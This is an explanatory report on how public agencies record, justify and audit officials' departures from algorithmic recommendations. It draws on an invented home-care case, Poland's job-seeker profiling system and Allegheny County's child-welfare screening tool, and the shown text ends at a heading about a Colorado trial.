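# How public bodies record and justify departures from algorithmic recommendations when they allocate resources

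## What counts as a departure from an algorithm's recommendation

Public bodies in many countries use algorithms to help decide who receives a scarce service or payment. The algorithm may be a simple points table or a statistical model fitted to past cases. In many of these systems, an official still makes the final decision and sometimes departs from the algorithm's recommendation. Programmes vary widely in what the official must then write down and who reads it.

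In an invented example, a woman of 82 applies to her council for home care. An assessor visits, asks 20 set questions about her washing, dressing, memory and mobility, and enters the answers in a program. The program adds up the points and recommends level 3 on a scale of 6, which pays for 10 hours of help a week. The assessor thinks level 5, or 18 hours, is right because the woman gets up at night and has twice left the stove on, and none of the questions cover the night. Her daughter says she has slept on her mother's sofa for two months and cannot go on.

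A *recommendation* is the score, rank, category or default that an algorithm gives an official for one case. A *departure* is a final decision that differs from the recommendation. If the algorithm recommends level 3 and the council grants level 5, the council has departed from the recommendation. An objection to level 3 from the applicant's daughter is not a departure, though it may be a good ground for one. An *override* is the act by which the assessor replaces level 3 with level 5, in a system that allows it. The *departure rate* is the number of departures divided by the number of cases that had a recommendation. If the council decided 400 such cases last year and 36 ended at a level other than the one recommended, its rate was 9 percent.

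The council may want to know why the assessor departed from the recommendation. The assessor could give a *reason code* by picking "night-time needs" from a fixed list, or a *free-text reason* by describing the stove in their own words. The council might also demand *sign-off*, a second person's approval before the departure takes effect. Under a rule of *symmetric reasons*, the assessor would have to explain choosing level 3 as well as choosing level 5.

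The departure rate does not capture two other cases, because in both the file shows that the official agreed with the algorithm. The assessor could falsely record that the woman cannot dress herself so that the program produces level 5. This is *input adjustment*, which means changing the data so that the algorithm gives the result the official wants. Or the assessor could accept level 3 despite the stove, because the program proposed it. This would be *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

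### Why officials have discretion

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the political scientist Michael Lipsky (1980) gave the classic explanation of why staff keep wide discretion over benefits and penalties in street-level bureaucracies, the schools, welfare offices, police departments and other agencies whose staff deal directly with citizens. He offered three reasons why managers cannot remove that discretion. Many situations are too complicated for a programmed procedure. Many call for a response to the particular person, since the public wants compassion from its agencies as well as impartiality. Discretion also sustains workers' self-respect and clients' belief that the worker can help them, which gives the welfare state some of its legitimacy. In addition, resources are chronically short, so staff with too many cases must ration their time whatever the rules say. The political theorist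 Bernardo Zacka, in Rorotoko's *Bernardo Zacka* (2018), adds that directives are often vague and conflicting. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, 2026) applies the theory to algorithms, arguing that front-line staff override a recommendation when, in their professional judgment, doing so would meaningfully improve the outcome.

Officials also use discretion to favour people. In 1968 the Boston Housing Authority adopted a fixed rule to integrate its projects racially, under which staff could offer an applicant a place only in the three projects with the highest vacancy ratios. Lipsky describes how staff favoured some applicants, mostly elderly white people, without needing to override the rule. They told these applicants how to qualify as emergencies, and they found some files while others stayed lost. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concludes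 from experiments on algorithmic advice that people usually misjudge when to diverge from it. A departure is therefore not evidence of good or bad judgment until someone knows the reason for it.

### How the recommendation is produced and delivered

The home-care program applies fixed points. People chose the questions and the weights in advance, and the same answers always give the same level.

Ranking rules place applicants relative to one another. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) analyses two basic forms. One is the hierarchical rule, which serves the highest category first and works down until the budget runs out. Suppose a city has 100 flats for three categories of 60, 80 and 200 people. All 60 people in the first category get a flat. The 80 in the second compete for the remaining 40, so each has a 50 percent chance if, as Moon and Guha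 assume, their chances are equal. The 200 in the third get nothing. Adding one person to the first category would lower the chance of everyone in the second by 1.25 percentage points.

A weighted rule instead gives every category a share of the flats. If there are B flats and the weights add up to W, each person in a category of n people with weight w has a (w × B) / (n × W) chance of getting a flat, capped at 1. Weights of 50, 30 and 20 would give people in the city's three categories chances of about 83, 38 and 10 percent.

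The form of the rule affects what can count as a departure. Under the hierarchical rule, an official who houses somebody from the third category departs from the recommendation and denies a flat to somebody in a higher category, whose name will not appear in the successful applicant's file. A weighted rule on its own determines how many people in each category get a flat, but not which ones, so no individual case has a recommendation until the agency adds a way of choosing among them.

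Moon and Guha report that homelessness services in North America increasingly use learned risk scores, which come from models fitted to past cases, to decide whom to help first. Such a score estimates the probability of an event, such as long-term homelessness, and is not itself a recommendation. If the model gives a risk of 0.7 and the official offers no flat, the decision is a departure only if the agency has set a threshold above which it expects an offer.

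What counts as a departure also depends on how the tool delivers its result. The official may see a bare number beside the file, a default that takes effect unless somebody changes it, or a binding result that goes straight to payment. Some tools give no recommendation to depart from. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena and colleagues, 2021) describes an eight-month study of a child-welfare agency in the midwestern United States, where teams scored each case on seven domains of trauma and recovery to guide discussion. The agency's leaders resisted a single overall index because, in their view, staff are more likely to manipulate an assessment tied to one number.

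### Changing the inputs

Saxena and colleagues studied a child-welfare agency that the state required to use CANS (Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths), a scoring form designed to describe a child's needs and plan services. The state then tied foster parents' payments to the form, paying more for higher mental-health needs. The researchers found that caseworkers, who could not change the rate itself, raised the scores when foster parents objected to it. Interviewees complained in 18 of 20 interviews that the tool left no room for discretion, and 10 said that new caseworkers learned from colleagues how to game it.

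Anyone counting departures at this agency would have found few or none. The inflated scores also stay in the child's file and can mislead staff who use the same form to plan therapy. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) reports that foster parents exaggerated children's behaviour for money, and that caseworkers gamed the tool to keep a child's placement from collapsing when good foster homes were scarce. It treats the caseworkers' gaming as "repair work", extra labour to make the tool serve clients.

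Input adjustment is older than software. Lipsky describes US Veterans Administration hospitals, which could treat outpatients only if they expected to admit them later. Doctors put patients in this "pre-bedcare" category and then seldom admitted them. The pattern became plain when the administration allowed ordinary outpatient care. One hospital's new programme took 148 patients in five months, while its pre-bedcare list fell from 122 to 73.

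### Four rules for departures

An agency can adopt one of four rules for departures from an algorithm's recommendation. It can let assessors depart freely, by entering a different level. It can require them to give a reason, as a code or in free text. It can require a manager's approval, which takes the manager's time and means the assessor has to persuade them. Or it can forbid departures, as in Australia's home-care funding, where no human decision-maker can override the calculated package, according to the policy paper *A new framework for automated decision-making in government*.

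In *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, Kazim and Tomlinson (2023) argue that a United Kingdom official who is free to depart from an automated recommendation may still act unlawfully by following it without reflection. This may "fetter" the official's discretion, which means treating as closed a choice that the law leaves open. No court had applied this principle to automation bias when they wrote.

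When officials must give reasons only for departing from a recommendation, agreeing takes less work than disagreeing. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses an example, Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals, in which a generative AI model drafts a ruling from the hearing transcript and the documents. A referee who agrees signs the draft, while one who disagrees must revise it, and the agency then investigates the discrepancy. The state hoped to cut the work from three hours to five minutes, a target that a referee who often disagrees can hardly meet. Requiring reasons for agreement too would remove part of this imbalance, but it would add writing to every routine case.

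### What a complete record contains

The table sets out the parts of a full record for the home-care case, with the loss that follows if one is missing.

| Part | Home-care case | What a reader cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The 20 answers, dated | Find a wrong or adjusted answer |
| Version of the algorithm | Points table in force on 3 March | Recalculate the score |
| Output | 41 points, level 3 | Tell whether the council departed |
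| Official's view before seeing the output | Level 5 | Distinguish agreement from deference |
| Official's view afterwards | Still level 5 | See whether the output changed the official's mind |
| Views of those affected | Daughter covers the nights and cannot continue | Check whether the official dealt with their account |
| Decision | Level 5, with a review after six months | Know what the woman receives, and for how long |
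| Reason | Night-time risk, which no question covers | Contest the decision or learn from it |
| Approver | Team manager, 5 March | Hold the right person responsible |

Some of these parts are standard advice. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, in *Automated Decision-making* (2025), tells Australian agencies to keep an audit trail that lets them retrieve each decision point, links every stage to the person with legal authority for it, and logs changes to the system. Agencies that must process backdated decisions may also need to run earlier versions of their rules.

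The official's first view is more demanding to record, and the case for recording it rests on automation bias. Kazim and Tomlinson trace the idea to research on aircraft cockpits and cite a review of 74 studies that found the effect across several fields. Evidence from public administration is weaker. In three Dutch experiments with 2,854 participants, people were no more likely to follow a numerical prediction when they believed an algorithm had produced it than when they believed a person had. In one of the experiments, however, participants relied more on a low score when it concerned a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes the opposite failing, "algorithm aversion", a preference for human judgment even where the evidence clearly favours the algorithm. If the record begins after the official has seen the output, a reader cannot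 distinguish any of these effects from independent judgment.

A record can have every field filled in and still be inadequate. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) calls a decision record sufficient if it is true and lets a reader explain the decision, know its limits, re-derive it and challenge it. Brandes seeded 164 defects in synthetic records and ran a standard format check. The check caught all 51 records that lacked a required section but none of the other 113, which had faults such as empty answers or a rule citing evidence the record did not list. He counts a free-text reason as generic if it would be equally true of any decision of the same type and ground, a test that suits public bodies well. "Client has higher needs" is generic because it fits every move from level 3 to level 5. Brandes also examined 25 real explanations from online platforms that had restricted content or accounts,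 and found 18 whose free text never explained why the item broke the rule. The sample is small and comes from another field, but public bodies face the same temptation to use stock wording.

Nobody can confirm from the record alone that it is true. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues who adjusted the timing and content of records or falsified them. A supervisor who doubts the assessor's answers has to visit the woman or compare the answers with someone else's notes.

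### Four uses of the record

The first reader is the person affected. To contest a decision, the woman or her daughter needs the inputs, the reason and an address for the appeal. The reason must also date from the time of the decision. Brandes notes that US courts judge an agency on the grounds it gave when it acted and distrust later rationalisations. An override can also complicate the appeal. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel asks officials who commission legislation to consider whether a decision that replaces the system's is open to merits review, which is a fresh look at the whole decision (*Instructor Guidance Note Automated decision making*, 2026).

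Supervisors use records of departures to compare officials. They have reason to question both an assessor who departs from the recommendation in 30 percent of cases and one who never does, but the rate doesn't explain either pattern. An assessor may never depart because the algorithm is accurate, because of automation bias, or because they adjust the inputs to change the recommendation.

Records also help an agency find faults in the algorithm. If 30 of the council's 36 departures carry the code for night-time needs, the questionnaire probably lacks a question about them. But departures reveal only the faults that officials noticed and acted on, so the agency also needs to record officials' first views, or their reasons for agreeing, in cases where they followed the recommendation. Some faults come from how the agency bought or built the system, so *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021)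 calls for records at every stage from commissioning to investigation.

The last use is public accountability. The OAIC, Australia's information regulator, recommends in *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* that agencies publish a list of the decisions for which they use automation, the types of system involved and their policies on using it. Publishing a departure rate as well would show how often officials follow the result. *Accountability Capture* (2025) points out that what a record must hold depends on who will read it, and these readers' needs conflict. The council can publish a count of reason codes, but that would not help the daughter win an appeal. She needs the sentence about the stove, which the council cannot publish.

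## Poland: a typed reason for every changed job-seeker profile

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a computer program to sort unemployed people into three groups, each with different access to training, subsidised work and other help. Staff could change the group the program recommended, but they had to type a reason. In the first six months, they changed fewer than 1 in 100 recommendations.

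The Ministry of Labour and Social Policy began work on the program in 2012, when unemployment had reached 13.4 percent. Money for helping people back to work was short. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) reports that fewer than 13 in every 100 registered unemployed people received such help in 2011. The groups with legal priority made up around 90 percent of the unemployed, so in practice job centres chose whom to help. The ministry had no direct authority over these choices because the job centres belonged to local government, but it did develop the software they used.

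### Twenty-four items and three profiles

The algorithm was a fixed scoring rule, although at least one published article wrongly describes it as artificial intelligence. It used 24 items, eight of which came from the job centre's database: age, sex, education, work experience, foreign languages, disability, length of unemployment and past refusals of help. A staff member called a client counsellor filled in the other 16 during an interview by ticking answers from a list.

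Each answer carried between 0 and 8 points, and more points meant poorer prospects. The program added up the points on two scales, "distance from the labour market" and "readiness to enter or return to the labour market". It then applied coefficients and compared the result with fixed boundaries to recommend one of three "profiles of assistance". Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"), note that speaking no foreign language added 7 points to a person's distance from the labour market, more than being out of work for two years or more (6 points) or being over 50 (5 points).

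The profile determined what a person could apply for. The shares below are from the end of each year from 2015 to 2019.

| Profile | Assumed prospects | Help available | Share of the unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Best | Job placement; other programmes only in justified cases | About 2% |
| II | Middling | Job placement and careers advice, with the possibility of training, work experience, subsidised jobs or support for self-employment | 63–68% |
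| III | Poorest | No regular programmes; only optional or outsourced ones, where they existed | 29–35% |

People in profile II could lose their registration if they refused to cooperate. People in profile III had neither the right nor the duty to take part in regular programmes, and few of them got into the optional ones. Poland's Supreme Audit Office concluded that this lack of support helped to keep the group unemployed. A counsellor who moved someone on the boundary from profile III to profile II therefore gave them access to most of the job centre's help.

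### Accepting or changing the profile

Once the counsellor had completed the questionnaire, the program displayed a profile, which the counsellor could accept without giving a reason. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018) reports that counsellors who did not accept the profile selected another and typed a justification, and that the software stored the change. A warning highlighted in green reminded counsellors that the system recorded every change of profile.

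In its handbook, the ministry advised counsellors that they could change a profile if a person's attitude did not seem to match their answers. This advice reflected a suspicion that people would lie to get help. For the same reason, the ministry told counsellors to hide the list of answers from interviewees and kept the scoring secret.

The typed reason was of little use to the person it concerned. Unemployed people could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked, and the rules did not let them appeal against the profile. One person the researchers interviewed did not know that the profiles existed.

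The ministry analysed counsellors' reasons in a 2014 report and considered reprogramming the algorithm to anticipate their changes. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska found no sign that it did, but the ministry redrew the boundaries between profiles partly because of these changes. It was thus correcting the algorithm with evidence from the few cases in which a counsellor had been willing to type a reason.

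### How rarely counsellors departed from the recommendation

Counsellors changed the assigned profile in 0.58 percent of all profilings in the system's first half-year, in 2014, according to ministry data. About half of the counsellors changed at least one profile, but in 32 percent of job centres nobody changed any.

AlgorithmWatch, in *Poland*, gives two reasons for the low rate. Staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a change. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska add that counsellors knew the ministry could inspect their changes.

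Counsellors had very little time. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. The average profiling interview in December of that year took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to complete. A two-minute justification would have made the average interview more than a third longer.

In a later study, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, used interviews, documents and statistics to examine why counsellors who were critical of the algorithm were still reluctant to override it. They concluded that the reluctance depended on context, and they traced it to three levels:

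- **Policy:** the ministry's aims were ambiguous, and the software kept counsellors under surveillance. The ministry wanted staff to have the final say, but it also wanted decisions to be more uniform.
- **Organisation:** local managers stood between the policy and their staff, and working conditions left little room for second thoughts.
- **Individual:** counsellors differed in how they saw their responsibility for the decision and in their use of workarounds.

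Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, adds professionalism and technology to the policy and organisational factors. She argues that earlier research attributed over-reliance on automated systems too narrowly to the limits of human cognition. The Polish evidence supports her. A counsellor who doubts a profile but accepts it to avoid trouble is not showing automation bias, although the file looks the same as if they were.

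### Changing the answers instead

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur report that counsellors also sometimes steered the profile before the program calculated it, through the data they entered. This input adjustment required no typed reason and triggered no warning.

Counsellors had a lot of discretion in the profiling interview. In 2019 Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues surveyed one randomly chosen counsellor in each of 190 job centres. Of these counsellors, 82 percent said they reworded the questions in at least half of their interviews, and 61 percent said they heard answers that were not on the list at least that often.

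The question about obstacles to work had more than 20 answers, but homelessness was not among them, and there was no box for "other". One counsellor ticked "too much competition" if the main problem seemed to be the lack of an address, and "lack of job search skills and self-presentation" if it seemed to be hygiene. This was not necessarily input adjustment, since the form had no correct answer to tick. Another strategy was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the score. Counsellors could have done this by choosing suitable answers, which was input adjustment and left no trace, or by changing the profile, which was a departure they had to explain.

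The 0.58 percent therefore understates how often counsellors shaped the outcome.

### Where the software diverged from the law

The typed reasons explained why counsellors had departed from software that itself departed from the law. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur compared the questionnaire and the handbook with the statute and ministerial regulation behind them, and used internal documents and 12 interviews to find out who had made the design choices.

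The statute required job centres to assign a profile appropriate to the person's needs. The regulation listed 15 factors to consider but gave them no weights, and a court later took this to mean that job centres should weigh them case by case. The software instead used fixed points. The regulation referred to a person's "reasons" for registering, but the questionnaire accepted only one. It also treated willingness to work without a contract as a sign of readiness for work, although Polish labour law requires a written contract.

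The largest divergence was in the boundaries between the profiles. The ministry set them so that about 20 percent of people would fall into profile I, 60 percent into profile II and 20 percent into profile III. It later changed the target to 15, 70 and 15 percent without telling parliament or the public. It estimated that the change would affect the classification of more than 10 percent of the unemployed. A first version of the algorithm, with points for each answer, existed in January 2013, more than a year before parliament passed the law, so the algorithm did not begin as a translation of the statute.

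These choices make the duty to give reasons look misplaced. A counsellor who moved someone from profile III to profile II because the person needed training had to justify the change, even though it applied the test in the statute. Counsellors did not have to justify accepting a profile that the ministry had calibrated to a quota.

### Acceptable profiles or deterred counsellors?

The departure rate may be low because counsellors found the profiles acceptable or because the rule deterred them from making changes.

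The ministry favoured the first. In its reports, it treated the algorithm as sound because staff had not opposed it en masse, and proposed relying on counsellors' intuition to identify wrong profiles. But it also knew that counsellors avoided making changes. In November 2014 it wrote to job centres encouraging them to correct profiles they thought wrong. It also added a list of standard justifications to the system, in effect introducing reason codes because free-text reasons were deterring counsellors from making changes.

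Some counsellors approved of the sorting. One described profile III as "a big plus" because the people in it needed only occasional short visits, which left more time for those the counsellor could help. Staff also believed many people in profile III had registered only to get free health insurance. But a counsellor could welcome a profile because it reduced the workload, whether or not it was accurate.

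There is little reason to think that the profiles were accurate. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska found that nobody had properly tested whether the scores measured a person's employment prospects. The ministry relied instead on Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that shows how closely the answers on a scale vary together. A scale can have a high alpha and still not predict who finds work. The designers also adjusted the points to raise alpha. For the readiness scale, it rose from 0.395 in the pilot to above 0.7, but for the distance scale it was still below the designers' threshold of 0.6 at the end of 2014.

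Because of these faults, the low departure rate cannot be used as proof that the algorithm worked, but the faults do not show that counsellors disagreed with individual profiles, since people can find the results of a badly built test plausible. In the government's own evaluation, cited by AlgorithmWatch, 44 percent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 percent wanted the system changed. This does not show disagreement with individual profiles either.

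The 2019 survey is the most direct evidence of deterrence. It asked counsellors what they did when a profile seemed wrong to them:

| Response to a profile that seemed wrong | Share of counsellors |
|---|---|
| Always changed it | 18% |
| Usually changed it | 40% |
| Changed it about half the time | 9% |
| Usually left it | 24% |
| Never changed it | 9% |

A third of counsellors thus usually or always left in place a profile they believed to be wrong. These answers also allow a rough estimate of how often counsellors doubted a profile, whether or not they changed it. If "usually changed" means changing three in four doubted profiles and "usually left" means changing one in four, counsellors corrected nearly 60 percent of the profiles they doubted. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, citing the 2022 study, report that counsellors corrected less than 4 percent of profiles. On those figures, counsellors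 doubted at most about 7 percent of profiles.

Both explanations seem to be partly right. Deterrence may have prevented two in five of the changes that counsellors thought justified, but counsellors apparently had no objection to most profiles. The estimate depends on counsellors' own accounts of their behaviour and leaves out cases in which they had already adjusted the answers. It also describes the system after five years. Deterrence was probably stronger in 2014, when counsellors had to profile everyone already on the register and did not yet have a list of standard justifications.

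Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska think changes probably became more common after the first months. That would fit the deterrence explanation, since giving a reason had become easier. But the ministry also redrew the boundaries between profiles in 2015, and the initial rush had passed, so the increase cannot all be attributed to the new list. Automation bias may also explain some of the agreement, but the software did not store counsellors' first views, so its records cannot be used to test this.

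### How the system ended

The challenge that ended profiling concerned data protection and had little to do with overrides. In 2015 the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, asked the ministry to disclose the algorithm. The ministry refused, but in April 2016 an administrative court ruled in the foundation's favour. Panoptykon then published the questions and scoring rules, which helped unemployed people understand their profiles and, in some cases, manipulate them.

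The human rights commissioner, who brought the decisive case, approved of profiling in principle because help for the unemployed urgently needed better management, but doubted that the procedure was constitutional (Rzecznik Praw Obywatelskich, 2016). In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal agreed, holding that parliament had to specify in the statute which personal data the system used and could not leave this to a minister's regulation. The Supreme Audit Office had meanwhile found profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory, partly because the scoring treated women differently from men.

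After the Tribunal's objection, the government chose to abolish profiling, and job centres stopped using it in 2019. Parliament could have answered the objection by moving the list of data into the statute, but as Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur point out, the differences between the law and the algorithm would have remained.

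## US child protection: overriding a risk score

Between December 2016 and November 2018, a statistical model in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, recommended automatic investigation for the families it rated most likely to lose a child to foster care. Staff rejected 39 percent of these recommendations. Polish counsellors could also override their system, but they changed fewer than 1 in 100 profiles in its first six months. The Allegheny rate shows that staff were willing to disagree with the algorithm, but not whether they were right to, or who gained and lost when they did.

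### Which families to investigate

Child protection agencies in the United States receive about four million reports of suspected abuse or neglect a year. They cannot visit every family, and staff have only minutes to choose which reports to investigate (Grimon and Mills, *Better Together?*, 2026). Staff either "screen in" a report, which means sending an investigator, or "screen out" the report, which means closing it without an investigation.

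Few families ask for an investigator's visit, as they might for home care or job training. A visit can protect a child from violence, but it can also be intrusive and traumatic. If staff wrongly screen out a report, a child may come to harm, and if they wrongly screen one in, they intrude on a family and leave the investigator less time for others.

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate reports of physical or sexual abuse. The county can choose whether to investigate "general protective services" reports, which concern risks such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. These made up 79 percent of reports in 2017, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). A call screener takes the report, searches the county's databases and recommends a response, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

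Before Allegheny County had a risk-scoring tool, screeners could look up a family's history but had no efficient way to take it all in. According to an April 2024 research summary by the county's Department of Human Services, they sent investigators to nearly half of the families at lowest risk but only three in four of those at highest risk.

### The score and its defaults

Allegheny County introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a learned model, in August 2016. Its developers fitted the first version to nearly 77,000 reports from 2010 to 2014, using about 800 items of administrative data. The tool scores each report from 1 to 20. The current version estimates the chance that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years. The county's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score more loosely, as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm". A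 removal order is only a proxy for harm, because children can suffer harm without one.

Version 1 combined two models, one predicting removal and the other a further report about the same child. Staff saw only the highest score that either model gave to any child in the household, but the default recommendation to investigate depended on the removal model alone. Two reports could therefore both show a score of 19 while only one carried the recommendation. Later versions dropped the prediction of further reports because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

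The defaults have changed over time:

| Date | Default to investigate | Default not to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2018 (version 1) | Removal score of 18 or more for at least one child | None in the county's 2019 account |
| By 2022 | Score of 18 or more | Some reports carried a screen-out message |
| April 2024 | Score of 18–20 and at least one child under 16 | Score of 1–12 and every child aged 7 or over |

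Under the 2024 rules, when a case meets the conditions for the high-risk default, the screener sees "high-risk protocol" instead of a number. The software then preselects the decision, and the intake supervisor may override it in either direction. The county says supervisors regularly do this. The county's website still describes the tool as in use.

A decision counts as a departure only if it goes against a default. A supervisor who screens out a report with a score of 15 has not departed from a recommendation, because the county has set no default for that score. An override rate for this tool therefore leaves out every report that did not meet the conditions for a default.

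### What staff record when they override

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County. A screener could recommend against the score, but only a supervisor could override the default. To screen out a high-risk report, staff had to write a free-text reason. The tool's designers hoped this extra work would make staff reflect, and staff could also use the text to report scores they thought were wrong.

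Staff found the writing tedious and doubted that anyone used it. One supervisor said that messages usually went unacknowledged. Others had received replies explaining why the score was right, and some had given up sending feedback. The county had made at least one change that staff wanted, adding broad categories of allegation to the model's inputs in 2018. But a category such as "Parent/Child Conflict" omits the details that a screener hears on the telephone.

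The reasons staff gave the researchers were often specific. In one case, the model appeared to have counted a father's record against the family, although he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In others, parents in a custody dispute had reported each other repeatedly, and each report could push the score up. Reasons like these meet the test for a free-text reason because they would not apply equally to every other case. They could also help the county find recurring faults in the model.

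However, the text covers only the disagreements that staff chose to pursue. An analytics team discussed the override rate at monthly meetings, and staff believed that in some months they had crossed an unspoken limit. Some said they had followed a high-risk default against their own judgment so they would not be accused of not using the tool, and in those cases the files would show agreement. The investigators on these cases could not see the score, so supervisors struggled to explain to them why they had to visit a family that seemed to be in no danger.

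Kawakami and colleagues also found some evidence that staff adjusted the model's inputs. The county told staff little about how the model worked, partly to stop them manipulating it, so they experimented. They would leave a relative out of the calculation, run the score, then put the relative back and compare the results, mostly to learn about the model. But one worker, who believed that the type of allegation affected the score, did not want to enter too many allegations if they might raise it unfairly. Leaving some out could change the recommendation without creating an override.

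### What a 39 percent departure rate shows

The 61 percent agreement rate covers only reports that carried the automatic recommendation to investigate. It is not comparable with the Polish rate, which covers every profile, including the many that nobody had reason to doubt. Allegheny's screeners could also talk to the caller and consult a supervisor, while Polish counsellors had very little time.

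The department's 2024 summary gives a lower estimate for Allegheny, citing research from 2018 in which supervisors overrode about a quarter of the automatic recommendations. The studies cover different periods and may count different sets of reports, so the gap between their figures does not show that staff began overriding the tool more often.

Despite the overrides, the tool changed which families the county investigated. The extended version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, compared decisions from before and after August 2016, excluding reports on which staff had no discretion. Among reports that met the condition for automatic investigation, the share screened in rose from 65 to 77 percent. Among the rest, it fell from 61 to 49 percent. Investigators, who had not seen the score, also offered services to 17 percent of the families they visited,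 up from 14 percent.

The county's 2019 evaluation had more mixed results. Families whom staff had screened out were no less likely than before to be reported again within two months. The evaluators also found no sign that individual screeners had become more consistent, but with data on only 11 screeners, they could have detected only a very large change. All these results describe version 1, which the county has since replaced, and none shows whether a particular override was correct.

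### When the tool displayed the wrong score

A technical fault let researchers study that question through an experiment that would have been unethical to run on purpose. After the launch, the county discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, which left parts of families' histories out of the calculation. Staff had therefore seen incorrect scores, though most of the errors were small.

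Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova compared the score staff saw with the score the model should have produced for 10,946 reports from August 2016 to December 2017. They then compared reports with the same correct score. If staff had followed the displayed score, they would have screened in fewer of the families whose displayed score was too low.

When an error made a family's score too low, the odds that staff would investigate were about 70 percent higher than for families with the same correct score and no error. These investigations appear to have been justified, because among the families investigated, those with scores that were too low were considerably more likely to receive services or have an old case reopened. Staff evidently acted on other signs of danger.

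When the tool wrongly recommended automatic investigation, staff seemed more likely to investigate the family, and the investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. This would fit automation bias, but the tool made this error in only 41 reports, and the differences were not statistically significant by the study's standard.

Errors were also easier to correct when the score was too low, because staff could investigate without overriding anything. A screener who disagreed with a mistaken recommendation to investigate needed a supervisor's approval. The researchers suggest that this requirement may have led staff to follow false alarms. Their evidence is thin, but it fits what staff later told Kawakami and colleagues about the pressure to agree.

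The study cannot show that anyone recognised a score as wrong. The fault did not occur at random, so families with scores that were too low may have been in more danger in ways that the correct score also missed. Staff could still see the original records, and many had learned the job before the tool existed, so a newer screener who had always worked with a score might do worse.

### The dispute over race

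Critics feared that a model fitted to county records would repeat the county's past treatment of Black families. Research has found that staff reduced the racial disparity in the tool's scores, but also that the tool reduced the racial disparity in staff decisions. These findings seem to conflict.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared staff decisions with those the score alone would have produced. It found that staff judgments narrowed the gap between Black and white children, whether or not staff intended this. A summary by GroupLens (2022), a research group, describes a worker who disregarded a prison term from ten years earlier because it had no bearing on the present report.

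Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova made the same comparison and also included the period before the tool was introduced. To model decisions based on the score alone, they assumed that the county would investigate as many reports as it actually did, starting with the highest scores.

| Who decided | Screened in, reports with a Black child | Screened in, other reports | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 points |
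| Staff, with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
| The score alone | 66% | 51% | 15 points |

The score alone would have produced a wider gap between groups than staff did. But the gap was the same before and after the county introduced the tool.

Rittenhouse and colleagues (2026) found instead that the tool reduced disparities in both screening and removals. They compared staff decisions made with and without the tool, and did not estimate what the score alone would have done. According to the county's 2024 summary, an earlier version of their study found that the gap in screening for the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points, and the gap in removals among investigated families fell from 4.3 to 1.2 points.

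These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues. A score can be more unequal than staff decisions and still help staff decide more equally, for example by showing them that a Black family they were inclined to investigate has a low score.

Rittenhouse and colleagues disagree with Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, who found no change. Part of the disagreement may come from the method. Rittenhouse and colleagues used reports that the tool did not affect to estimate how the gap would have changed without the tool. If the gap was widening among those reports, a gap that stayed at 9 points elsewhere would count as an improvement. The periods also differ. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova's figures end in 2017, while the county's chart of Rittenhouse and colleagues' results uses version 3 scores from July 2019 to December 2020.

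A smaller gap is also not a benefit in itself, because an agency can narrow it by investigating more white families. The 2019 evaluation found a narrower gap in the share of children for whom the county opened a case, mainly because the county opened more cases for white children. That may have been right if those children needed help. Rittenhouse and colleagues examined errors in both directions and concluded that the change had improved the welfare of both Black and white children.

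An audit of overrides by race would not have shown how staff narrowed the racial gap. The original version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found no racial difference in staff's willingness to follow the tool, although some studies of bail judges have found one. The later version attributed the smaller gap to the other information that staff used in every case, including those where they did not override the tool.

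Parents have had little part in this dispute. The county's summary describes seven discussion groups with 35 people, including parents, lawyers and social workers. The participants were mostly hostile to such tools. They feared the tools would widen surveillance of families, and they wanted the people affected to have more say. The county replied that many of the concerns did not appear justified, and noted that nobody had shown the participants the evidence on racial gaps.

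### A randomised trial in Colorado

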